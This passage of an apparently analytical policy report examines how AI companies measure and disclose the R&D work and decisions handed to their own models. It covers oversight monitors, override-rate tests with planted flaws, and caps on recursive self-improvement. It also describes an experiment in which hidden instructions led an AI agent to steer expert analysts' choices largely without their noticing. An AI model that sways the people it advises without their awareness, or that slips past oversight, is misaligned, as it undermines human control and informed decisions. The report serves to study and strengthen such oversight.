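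They also want governments and organisations to track the human composition of decisive coalitions over time, because individual changes may not look alarming. Boudreaux's interview suggests simpler trends to follow: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task an AI system has authority over. An institution could track these without identifying any coalitions, and they are probably a more realistic starting point for most offices.

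The Washington Stand, an outlet of the Family Research Council, a Christian advocacy group, welcomes the report but does not test the model. Its commentary overstates RAND's position by saying that RAND recommends "enforceable" minimum thresholds set by NIST. RAND asks policymakers to consider minimums and suggests only that NIST could include coalition composition among its measures of risk. The commentary also calls for a legal duty on federal agencies to keep the trained staff and authority needed to restore human control.

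Moon and Boudreaux similarly recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. This means keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and arrangements for deliberation. An agency could test itself by switching off the software used for one kind of decision for a week and recording how many files its staff complete, how many of their decisions are upheld on appeal and how many people had to return from other work to help. If it repeated the test every year, a growing backlog would show that it was losing its ability to return to human decision-making.

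## The figures AI companies publish about work handed to their own models

No one has yet published values of RAND's metrics for a real institution. AI developers have come closest to publishing such figures about themselves. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave a figure for the extent to which AI carries out the research and development (R&D) for its next models. They did this voluntarily, although several proposals would make such reports compulsory. Each company chose what to count, and none counted decisions.

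### The automation scale

Anthropic used a scale that Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI proposed in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) criticises forecasters for extrapolating whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power, when they want to know how close AI is to doing AI research. Economists who study automation usually work from O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, but its descriptions are too broad for this purpose. One task listed for research scientists in computing is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

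Epoch AI's own list has more than 60 tasks in six categories. One category, "Run", includes monitoring training runs and keeping large computer clusters working. The researchers split a task whenever they thought AI would automate its parts at very different times. They divided tasks that need research taste especially finely, because people disagree about whether AI has it. They then rated each task from 0 to 5, on a scale now usually written AL0 to AL5. The last column of the table applies the definitions to a hypothetical engineer responsible for a training run.

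| Level | What AI does | Watching a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0: not used | Nothing | The engineer watches the charts and restarts the run after a crash |
| AL1: marginal | Helps occasionally, without changing how people work | She asks a chatbot what an error code means |
| AL2: assists | Speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script to plot the charts; she checks it and reads them |
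| AL3: collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls | AI reads the logs and lists likely causes of a crash; she decides what to try |
| AL4: leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | AI finds the fault and prepares a fix; she approves it |
| AL5: autonomous | Does everything, with little or no human involvement | AI repairs and restarts the run overnight while she sleeps |

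The step from AL3 to AL4 is the important one for decisions. At AL3 the engineer chooses what to try, whereas at AL4 she approves a choice the AI has already made. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she has formal authority in both cases but may have lost real authority in the second. Anthropic worries about the same step. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the risk as AI moving from collaborating to leading by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. But AL4 covers both an engineer who tests the fix for an hour and one who approves it without reading it.

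Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and expects the list to become outdated. For example, AI systems may never need to write a memo of key findings if they share information in other ways, and that task could then disappear without anyone having automated it.

### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI R&D its model Claude performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work (AL3 or above), and people did the rest with modest help from it or none. None of the work that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

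IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anthropic's method. It took about 15,000 R&D tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then researched how the company carries out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude assigned the automation level.

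Work records are better evidence than a survey of employees. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a staff survey on model use, but METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the small sample, the coarse questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. Work records avoid some of these problems, but they miss decisions made in conversation, of which there are probably many. Because Claude both researched and graded the tasks, a single misconception could also affect every grade. Anthropic has an interest in the result too, since investors who read its securities filing may like a high figure and regulators a low one. As a simple check, the people who did a few hundred of the tasks could grade them independently.

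The share of work that AI leads also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory has only two kinds of task. Each month it checks logs 90 times, spending ten minutes on each check, and designs ten experiments, spending six hours on each. If AI leads all the log checks and none of the design, it leads 50% of the kinds of task, 90% of the tasks and 20% of the working time. At Anthropic, 26% of the finest categories would be about 98 categories, while 26% of the sampled tasks would be about 3,900 tasks, and these need not be the same work. None of these weightings reflects importance, and a decision as important as which model to train next may take a few people one afternoon.

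Anthropic also published a count of what it called agent decisions. It analysed more than a billion of them from August 2026, and a monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000. Each agent decision was a single action, far smaller than an institutional decision. If 5,000 employees each made 100 decisions a day for 20 working days, they would make 10 million in total. Counting those together with the agent decisions would put AI's share at 99%, whatever the employees had decided.

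Another system examines what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from the flag rate that agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Safety reviewers therefore read at most one transcript in a million. Engineers presumably see more than that while using the agents, but the published figures don't show how much.

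### Agent workdays and code changes

OpenAI compares the time its agents run with the time its researchers work. In September 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. By November the ratio was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues. An agent workday is eight hours of running time and does not measure discoveries or successful experiments (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*). If ten agents each spend eight hours trying the same experiment with different settings, they add ten workdays but may produce only one useful result. A model that took twice as long to do the same tasks would double the count.

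The figures also depend on whether companies count sessions that are waiting for human input. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting. At that rate, a company could report a figure five times as high by counting all open sessions instead of only active ones.

OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), states that people still choose what to research, assess the ideas and results, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and OpenAI did not present the ratio as a measure of who decides. A November report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), examines where the agents' performance remains uneven. Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*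 (Udinmwen, 2026), but their success rate was 79% for checking training runs and only 25% for complex coding on inference software, which runs a finished model. A laboratory that relied on the average would trust the agents too little to check training runs and too much to write complex inference code.

According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

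These figures don't show which company has handed over more work, even though Anthropic's 26% is about twice the 12% left after subtracting Google's figure from 100%. People supervise and approve work at AL4, so all of Anthropic's 26% might count as steered by a human on Google's definition. If people had no part at all in Google's 12%, those changes were closer to AL5, where Anthropic reported nothing, and Google would seem to have gone further. The units also differ, since one task can involve dozens of code changes, and a task such as interpreting a result may involve none.

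A single laboratory could truthfully report all three figures for the same week. For example, its ten researchers might work a total of 50 days while their agents run for 285 days, which gives OpenAI's ratio of 5.7. The team might finish 100 tasks of equal weight, with AI leading 26 of them, and make 1,000 code changes, 880 of them with human steering or contributions. The published figures are therefore compatible with the three companies working in the same way or very differently.

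### What METR could and could not check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most extensive outside examination of an AI company so far. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on staffing and training compute (the computing power used to train models), and employee surveys over 11 weeks between August and October. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

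METR studied how much AI was speeding up research, which is different from the share of research that AI leads. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. According to Globaia's summary, the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. This is consistent with Anthropic's own figures, which include no AL5 work.

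A doubling may seem small for a company where AI writes most of the code, but the two are easy to reconcile. If coding once took a fraction *s* of researchers' time, and AI makes it *k* times faster while everything else takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

This is Amdahl's law. With *s* = 0.5, making coding eight times faster speeds up research by a factor of 1.8, and even instant coding would only double it. Kwa, a METR researcher, considers what this kind of bottleneck implies for Anthropic's report that its engineers were producing eight times as much code. A commenter on Kwa's post points out that if coding was half the job and progress needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, engineers can't usefully produce more than twice as much code as before. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's modelling. Anthropic says the eightfold rise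 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also had the right to redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely and say which findings depended on redacted material. Readers know roughly where evidence is missing but can't weigh it themselves. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

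That matters because people draw large conclusions from the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that by naive extrapolation, AI systems that build their own successors are less than a year away. Someone who doubts this can question the extrapolation but not most of the underlying data.

Anthropic's measurement of how much computing power it devotes to safety also went unverified. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR had planned to check it, but that it dropped out of the assessment's scope midway. Anthropic itself says computing power is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research, so this should have been one of the easier things to confirm.

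### Shares of work and shares of decisions

The amount of work AI does is a poor guide to how much it decides. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* considers a future in which people spend most of their time setting direction, which is a "single-digit fraction" of the work, and Claude does the rest. AI would then do more than 90% of the work without making any of the decisions about direction.

Pistillo and colleagues do not mention this difference in their summary, where they take the rise to 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing off important decisions such as safety assessments and deployment. The body of their report is more careful, describing decision-making as the least advanced part of the handover and saying that humans still control consequential decisions to go ahead or stop.

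Even an AI that cannot approve a launch may be making decisions. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. After the engineer's one choice to hand over the problem, Claude made all the choices about where to look. Few of these are decisions for which the company is answerable, since nobody would appeal against the choice of a debugging flag. But AI could work the same way on a safety test, where the choice of what to look at can determine whether anyone finds a problem.

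Anthropic has run one test that concerns judgement more directly. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and asked various Claude models what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the suggestion of the best November 2025 model to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For the best April 2026 model, the figure was 64%. Because Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the result doesn't show that Claude generally has better judgement than its researchers. Nor does it show what people actually let Claude decide. Still, if the trend continues, researchers will have more reason to accept Claude's suggestions.

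AI's share of work can also rise when people hand nothing over to it. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes what work a company does. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a class of errors at Anthropic, a job that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. If people at a laboratory lead 100 tasks a month, and AI then takes on another 100 that nobody would have attempted, AI's share rises from zero to 50% even though people still lead 100.

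### Saturation and averages

Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges was in the low single digits before February 2025. It passed 80% by May 2026 and 90% by November, so it can now rise by less than ten points, even if engineers stop reading the code altogether. The share of R&D at AL3 or above is also near its ceiling, so the AL4 share is the informative one for now. If that share also nears 100%, only the AL5 share will still be informative. Publishing the percentage at every level would avoid having to choose a new cut-off each time.

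OpenAI's ratio has no upper limit, but it becomes less informative as it grows. At 3.1 agent workdays per human workday, agents account for 76% of all workdays, and at 5.7 they account for 85%. Doubling the ratio again would raise their share to 92%. The ratio also doesn't measure who makes the important decisions, and it could rise to 100 whether people made all of them or none.

An average also doesn't show how AI-led tasks are distributed across lines of research. Suppose every line consists of ten tasks and AI leads 26% of tasks overall. If the AI-led tasks were scattered at random, the chance that AI leads all ten in a given line would be about one in 700,000. But automation probably clusters, because a project whose results are easy to check suits AI at nearly every stage. At the extreme, AI could lead every task in 26% of the lines and none in the others, and the company would still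 report 26%. Readers can't tell from Anthropic's categories which case is closer to the truth, because the categories group tasks by kind and a line of research includes many kinds.

Anthropic had at least one project close to that extreme in April 2026. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, but the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

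## Proposals to make AI companies report which decisions they delegate

Some months before the AI companies published those figures, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, had proposed 14 metrics for AI companies. One of these, Metric 7, comes close to a count of delegated decisions. It is a survey about the part AI played in the company's most important choices, such as launching or scaling up a training run, dividing computing power among teams, or deploying a model. For each decision, the researchers involved would tick every statement that applies:

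- AI generated the options that people chose from.
- AI supplied analysis or data that informed the decision.
- AI drafted the memo or other documents.
- People adopted AI's recommendation without significant changes.
- AI pointed out a risk that changed the decision.

They would also rate how crucial AI was overall and describe what kind of human oversight it had. Chan and colleagues suggest adding the survey to companies' existing approval procedures, such as the sign-off for a training run, so people would answer while they still remember what happened.

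The survey records agenda control, drafting and adopted recommendations separately, so it doesn't need a single cut-off for AI involvement. The last statement is a useful addition because AI can influence decisions in ways that few people would want to reduce. For example, software might spot a fault that leads the company to cancel a dangerous training run.

A company could still leave out important information by publishing only the total for each statement. Suppose it signed off 40 decisions in a quarter. AI generated the options for 20, and people adopted AI's recommendation almost unchanged in 20. If these are the same 20 decisions, AI both generated the options and settled the outcome in half of all cases. If they are different decisions, AI had a large part in all 40 but never did both. The totals are the same in either case, so a useful report would have to show which answers occurred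 together.

The answers also depend on what people consider "significant" or "crucial". Chan and colleagues warn that researchers might understate AI's involvement to protect their reputations. A company could check some answers against its records, for example by comparing the AI's recommendation with the version a manager signed. It would be harder to check whether AI generated the options, since people often discuss them before writing them down.

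### Actions that need no approval

If companies attach the survey to approvals, it will miss every decision that nobody has to approve, including those delegated completely to AI. For example, if an agent may start small training runs by itself, nobody would fill in the survey for those runs.

Metric 14, a list of the actions AI systems may take and the human approval each one requires, if any, would fill much of this gap. These actions could include changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data. For each action, the company would report the default rule and any notable exceptions. Chan and colleagues point out that written permissions may not match practice, because managers might grant exceptions easily or approve requests without much thought.

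A permission list doesn't show how often agents use each permission, but companies could add those counts from their logs. Together, the list and the counts would show what share of decisions agents make, which neither shows alone. For example, if people approve 40 training runs costing $10 million each, and agents start 360 runs costing $1,000 each without asking anyone, then agents made 90% of the decisions to start a run but committed less than 0.1% of the money.

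Chan and colleagues rate how feasible each metric is to collect and how sensitive the results would be. They treat subjectivity as a limitation of particular metrics rather than rating it separately. The table gives their ratings for the two decision metrics and four others, with a main weakness of each.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions (7) | Low to moderate | High | Relies on researchers' own judgement |
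| AI permission lists (14) | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the written rules |
| How researchers spend their time (8) | Moderate | Low to moderate | Time doesn't measure attention or quality |
| Defects in AI-generated work (9) | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | People disagree about what a defect is |
| How computing power is used (12) | Moderate to high | High | Market conditions also affect it |
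| Computing as a share of R&D spending (13) | High | Moderate | Prices also affect it |

The survey of decisions is among the hardest of these to collect and the most sensitive. The easiest to collect is computing as a share of spending, but it is almost useless for determining who makes decisions. A company that spends $800 million on computing and $200 million on everything else has a share of 80%. If chip prices double and its computing bill doubles with them, the share rises to 89%, even if the company delegates no more decisions to AI than before.

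The survey has a low feasibility rating, even though the form is simple and Chan and colleagues recommend it as one of the best starting points for companies that want to track oversight. The difficulty is in defining which decisions are high-stakes, and a company could take advantage of a loose definition. If training runs above $10 million require a sign-off, for example, a team could avoid the form by splitting a $30 million project into four runs of $7.5 million.

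Chan and colleagues expect the metrics to be most useful in combination. For example, more AI involvement in major decisions is more concerning if defects in AI-generated work are also rising. They also acknowledge that many of the metrics measure automation only after it has happened. If progress depends on one remaining human task, such as setting the direction of research, automating that task could greatly speed up AI development while barely changing the figures.

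### Apollo's proposed standard

In an Apollo Research report, Pistillo and colleagues divide AI development into execution, review and decision-making. Their proposed disclosures cover only review and decision-making, because they think the leading companies have almost finished handing execution over to AI.

To test their review process, companies would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden weakness, and report the share that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. US regulators already require similar tests elsewhere, such as showing airport screeners fake images of weapons on their X-ray screens. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers would catch in practice, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

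Companies would also report the time from an agent's action to the alert, from the alert to human review, and from review to a fix. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the alert came within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Faster alerts would have made little difference. A sudden increase in alerts could cause much longer delays. Anthropic's safety reviewers read about 50 transcripts a week, so at that rate 5,000 alerts would take them nearly two years, although the company could presumably assign more people in an emergency.

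Pistillo and colleagues divide decision-making into direction-setting (choosing which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run) and authorisation. Under their proposal, companies would report how automated each category of task is and identify any line of research in which AI leads every task. They would also report how much computing power agents may allocate to experiments without approval, and what access agents have to training runs and to the tests used to evaluate models.

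These resources matter because autonomy alone is a poor guide to what an agent can do. An agent that works entirely by itself but only makes code run faster has less influence over future models than one that can train and test them. Pistillo and colleagues would also count the combined resources of agents that can coordinate, since limits on each agent may do little to restrict what the group can do. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. If each could spend $100 a day without approval, together they could spend $3 million a day.

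Authorisation means approving a step whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if it were wrong. Here companies would first publish or submit a list of *non-delegable decisions*, which they commit to having humans make. Pistillo and colleagues suggest the list could include decisions about expensive training runs, internal and external deployment, weakening oversight of AI agents, and pausing development for safety reasons. In its November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said it was considering human review and approval of "certain decisions" but did not say which.

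Companies would then report an *override rate*, the share of deliberately flawed AI proposals that human approvers reject. They would test this because people may simply approve what AI proposes, as most of the experts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment did. But major decisions are rare, so a company could test only a few. If approvers reject four of five planted proposals, the measured override rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 99%. A company could run more tests on smaller decisions, although people may check those less carefully.

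The remaining disclosure would describe any case in which an AI agent made a non-delegable decision. If each company writes its own list of non-delegable decisions, this disclosure could reward the least cautious companies. A company that reserves three decisions for humans and reports no breaches will look safer than one that reserves 30 and reports two. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that the government develop a common list, which would largely solve this problem.

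None of these disclosures would show what fraction of its decisions a company has delegated. A simple improvement would be to attach the survey from Chan and colleagues to every decision on the common list. The government would then know which decisions a company reserves for people, how AI contributed to each decision, and how often approvers catch bad proposals.

### California's law and its proposed extension

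California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which passed in 2025 and took effect in 2026, already touches on the use of AI inside AI companies. In *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it a "very light-touch approach" and much narrower than an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed.

The law applies to developers of models above a certain computing threshold, and its main requirements apply to those with revenue of at least $500 million, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation. These companies must publish a safety framework on their websites. According to the Governor of California (2025), the framework must describe how the company has incorporated national and international standards and industry best practices. The law also creates a way for companies and the public to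 report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The part of the law most relevant to delegation requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. MultiState describes a catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. A company could comply by describing its precautions in general terms, without listing the decisions its agents make. The law would cover delegation only where it contributed to a risk of that size.

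A proposed extension would require more of AI companies. It follows the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September. The state's Government Operations Agency dated its recommendations 16 November 2026, and Governor Newsom released them two days later. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the recommendations, which include transparency about automated AI research and development. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the agency recommended mandatory reports similar to the automation levels that Anthropic published voluntarily.

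Such reports would at least be regular and mandatory. But, like Anthropic's figures, they would show little about who makes the decisions. Readers also couldn't tell from overall percentages whether AI runs any line of research by itself, unless companies had to identify any such lines, as Pistillo and colleagues propose.

The agency's other recommendations would make these figures matter more. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that they include independent testing throughout training and deployment, authority to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, and power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. To enforce a cap, the state would need to know how close a company was to it. Reports on automation could help, but a company near the cap would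 then have a strong reason to underreport its automation.

The recommendations have no legal force by themselves. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on them from January 2027.

### The federal bills

At the federal level, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Pistillo and colleagues describe it as requiring safety frameworks from frontier developers and giving the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers. It also aims to establish independent verification organisations to check companies' safety practices. In their view, existing and proposed laws mostly do not require companies to provide specific information about what they delegate to AI.

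*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan released a revised version on 19 November. It would add recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk and make federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. The new category brings the proposal closer to covering delegated decisions, because it would probably lead companies to explain how they manage the risk, but that is different from reporting which decisions they have delegated.

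Representative Whitesides's Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, introduced in August 2026, includes more direct questions about delegation, but only for developers who seek government testing. A company could get around the bill's phrase "without human review" by requiring a quick human click on every result and then saying that AI did nothing without review.

As of 20 November 2026, Hashim and colleagues considered the prospects for federal legislation within a few months grim but far from hopeless. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. California may therefore act first. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

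### Public or confidential reports

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Chan and colleagues rate the survey of major decisions as highly sensitive because it would probably reveal a company's strategy and how it makes decisions. A detailed permission list could show an attacker which systems an agent can change. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting for several metrics, including the survey, possibly publishing only industry-wide averages.

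Averages can mislead when so few companies are involved. If AI makes or settles 10% of major decisions at two companies and 70% at a third, the published average would be 30%, which describes none of them and hides the third company's much higher figure. Averages may also protect secrets poorly. If only two companies report, each can work out the other's figure from the average and its own.

Confidential reports to a government avoid both problems, because officials would see each company's figures. They might also contain more detail than companies would publish. But outsiders could not check the figures or tell whether officials had responded to them. Readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic already face a similar problem.

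Pistillo and colleagues propose that a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), develop the standard. Companies would report directly to the government, add the information to the safety reports that existing or proposed laws require, or do both. There are precedents for combining the two. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have also committed to sharing safety reports with the EU's AI Office.

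Companies could reasonably publish the list of decisions that may not be delegated to AI and a short account of each breach, because neither needs to reveal research plans. Chan and colleagues also consider general statements about permissions less sensitive, such as whether agents may change production code without review. Companies could give completed surveys, detailed permissions and computing budgets to the government in confidence. Whether to publish override rates is less clear, because doing so would put pressure on companies with careless approvers but would also let attackers see where a bad proposal was most likely to succeed.

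### Objections to compulsory reporting

Confidentiality wouldn't remove every concern about trade secrets. A government database describing how all the leading companies allocate computing power would be very valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. In 2024, many companies stopped disclosing even the computing power used for the main stage of training. The risk of a leak is a reason to collect less detail, and perhaps to let inspectors examine some records at the company instead of sending copies to the government.

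Companies might also be less honest in compulsory reports than in voluntary ones. Chan and colleagues note that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. The difference between AI that "collaborates" and AI that "leads" is partly a matter of opinion, so a company could report many tasks at the lower level without obviously lying. Outside checks would help, and both Chan and colleagues and Pistillo and colleagues recommend them. In September 2026, Newsom signed a law creating a system to certify independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks. These organisations could run the surveys themselves or check a sample of answers against internal documents.

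It may also be too early to set a standard. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found disagreement about how far the automation of AI research could go. If a rule used the wrong measure, companies could end up reporting a number that has lost most of its meaning, as the share of code written by AI already has. But until there is a standard, companies will continue to use different definitions, and their figures will remain impossible to compare.

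The risk is smaller for decisions than for tasks. The tasks of building a model change quickly, and AI may make some of them unnecessary. But as long as companies train and release models, a person or an AI will have to decide whether to start a large training run and whether a model is ready for release. A regulator could therefore standardise a short list of decisions now and revise the measures of AI's involvement later.

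The burden of reporting would vary greatly between the proposals. If a company signs off 200 major decisions a year and fills in a ten-minute survey for each, the surveys would take about 33 hours in total. Planting flaws across a company's systems, tracking defects and maintaining permission lists for every team would take much longer. If surveys are frequent, people could also start filling them in without thinking, or ask an AI system to do it.

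The costs would burden small developers most. SB 53 limits this by applying its main duties only to companies above the revenue threshold, whereas California's new recommendations call for baseline safety standards for all AI developers. Keeping the threshold for reports on delegated decisions seems reasonable at first, because the companies above it run the most agents and already have formal approval procedures. However, a company below it with very few employees could delegate a larger share of its decisions than any of them.

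## Whether a human who approves an AI proposal has made the decision

Suppose an AI system proposes an answer in each of a benefits office's 1,000 monthly cases, and officials approve 980 and reject 20. AI's share of the decisions is zero if the office counts every signed decision as human, and 98% if it counts every approved proposal as AI's. The office's records are compatible with both figures, because they show who had formal authority but not who had real authority. The same problem affects any decision share that includes approved proposals, including Anthropic's 26%, since people approve the work that AI leads.

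Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest asking whether the person has the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest what the system proposes. An office could find out most of this by interviewing its staff. A more direct test is to change the proposal at random and see whether the decision changes with it.

### An experiment with coin flips

Herdagdelen and colleagues ran such a test at Anthropic with 61 professional data analysts, of whom 50 worked with an AI agent and 11 chose to work without one. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the 50 as fairly expert. All had passed a test on causal inference (using statistics to work out what causes what), and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert.

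The analysts advised a fictional farming cooperative on whether to extend or discontinue an advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined. The board wanted to extend it if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%, but hadn't defined productivity. Each analyst therefore had to make four technical choices before giving a recommendation. Each choice had two defensible options and could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to change the recommendation.

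The agent was Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. For each choice, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. In text hidden from the analyst, the researchers instructed the agent to raise that option and make the best honest case for it. The agent could not invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The main result compared analysts whose agents favoured opposite options, so it did not include the 11 who worked without AI.

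| Choice | The two options | Analysts who took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or by production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms to cover | Those enrolled, or all members | 81% |

The average agreement rate is 86%, which overstates the agent's influence because an analyst who ignored it completely would still have agreed with it half the time. The paper also estimates that analysts chose an option 72 percentage points more often when their agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). Both figures would result if the agent settled 72% of the choices and the analysts made the other 28% independently, since half of those would match the agent's preference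 by chance (72 + 14 = 86).

On that reading, AI's share of these decisions was about 72%. Counting signatures would have given zero, and counting agreement 86%. The calculation assumes nobody picked an option because the agent opposed it, which seems safe enough here.

Forming an opinion beforehand only partly protected analysts from the agent's influence. In 38 cases, the analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its own. In those cases, analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's objections to two parts of it in a one-line reply.

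Which side the agent favoured had less direct effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured stopping, and the difference was not statistically significant. By that stage, most estimates were already above or below the board's threshold. But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four technical choices predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. A company that examined only final recommendations would therefore find little AI influence, because most of it came earlier, through choices that few companies would log as decisions.

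### Persuasion and deference

An agent with the opposite instructions would apparently have brought most of the same people to the opposite choice, so the outcome depended more on the coin toss that set the agent's instructions than on the analyst. One could still argue that the analysts made these decisions. A minister whose adviser persuades her has still decided, and an analyst who hears a good argument for weighting farms equally may simply agree with it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants were persuaded or just went along.

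It also matters whether the analysts considered both options. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the study, the agent seldom explained why a competent expert might prefer the other option. For 39% of the choices, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Those choices are easy to classify as delegated, but it is much harder to classify a choice where the analyst heard the case for each option and then sided with the agent.

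It is hard to tell these cases apart from the analysts' own accounts. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who sided with the agent on all four technical choices had an average confidence in their conclusions of 71 out of 100, compared with 73 for those who resisted at least once. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

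That is a problem for the survey of major decisions that Chan and colleagues propose. The analysts were answering a general question about their reasons, so a form that asked specifically about the agent would probably get more mentions of it. Still, checking the answers against the conversation logs would be sensible.

### How far the result generalises

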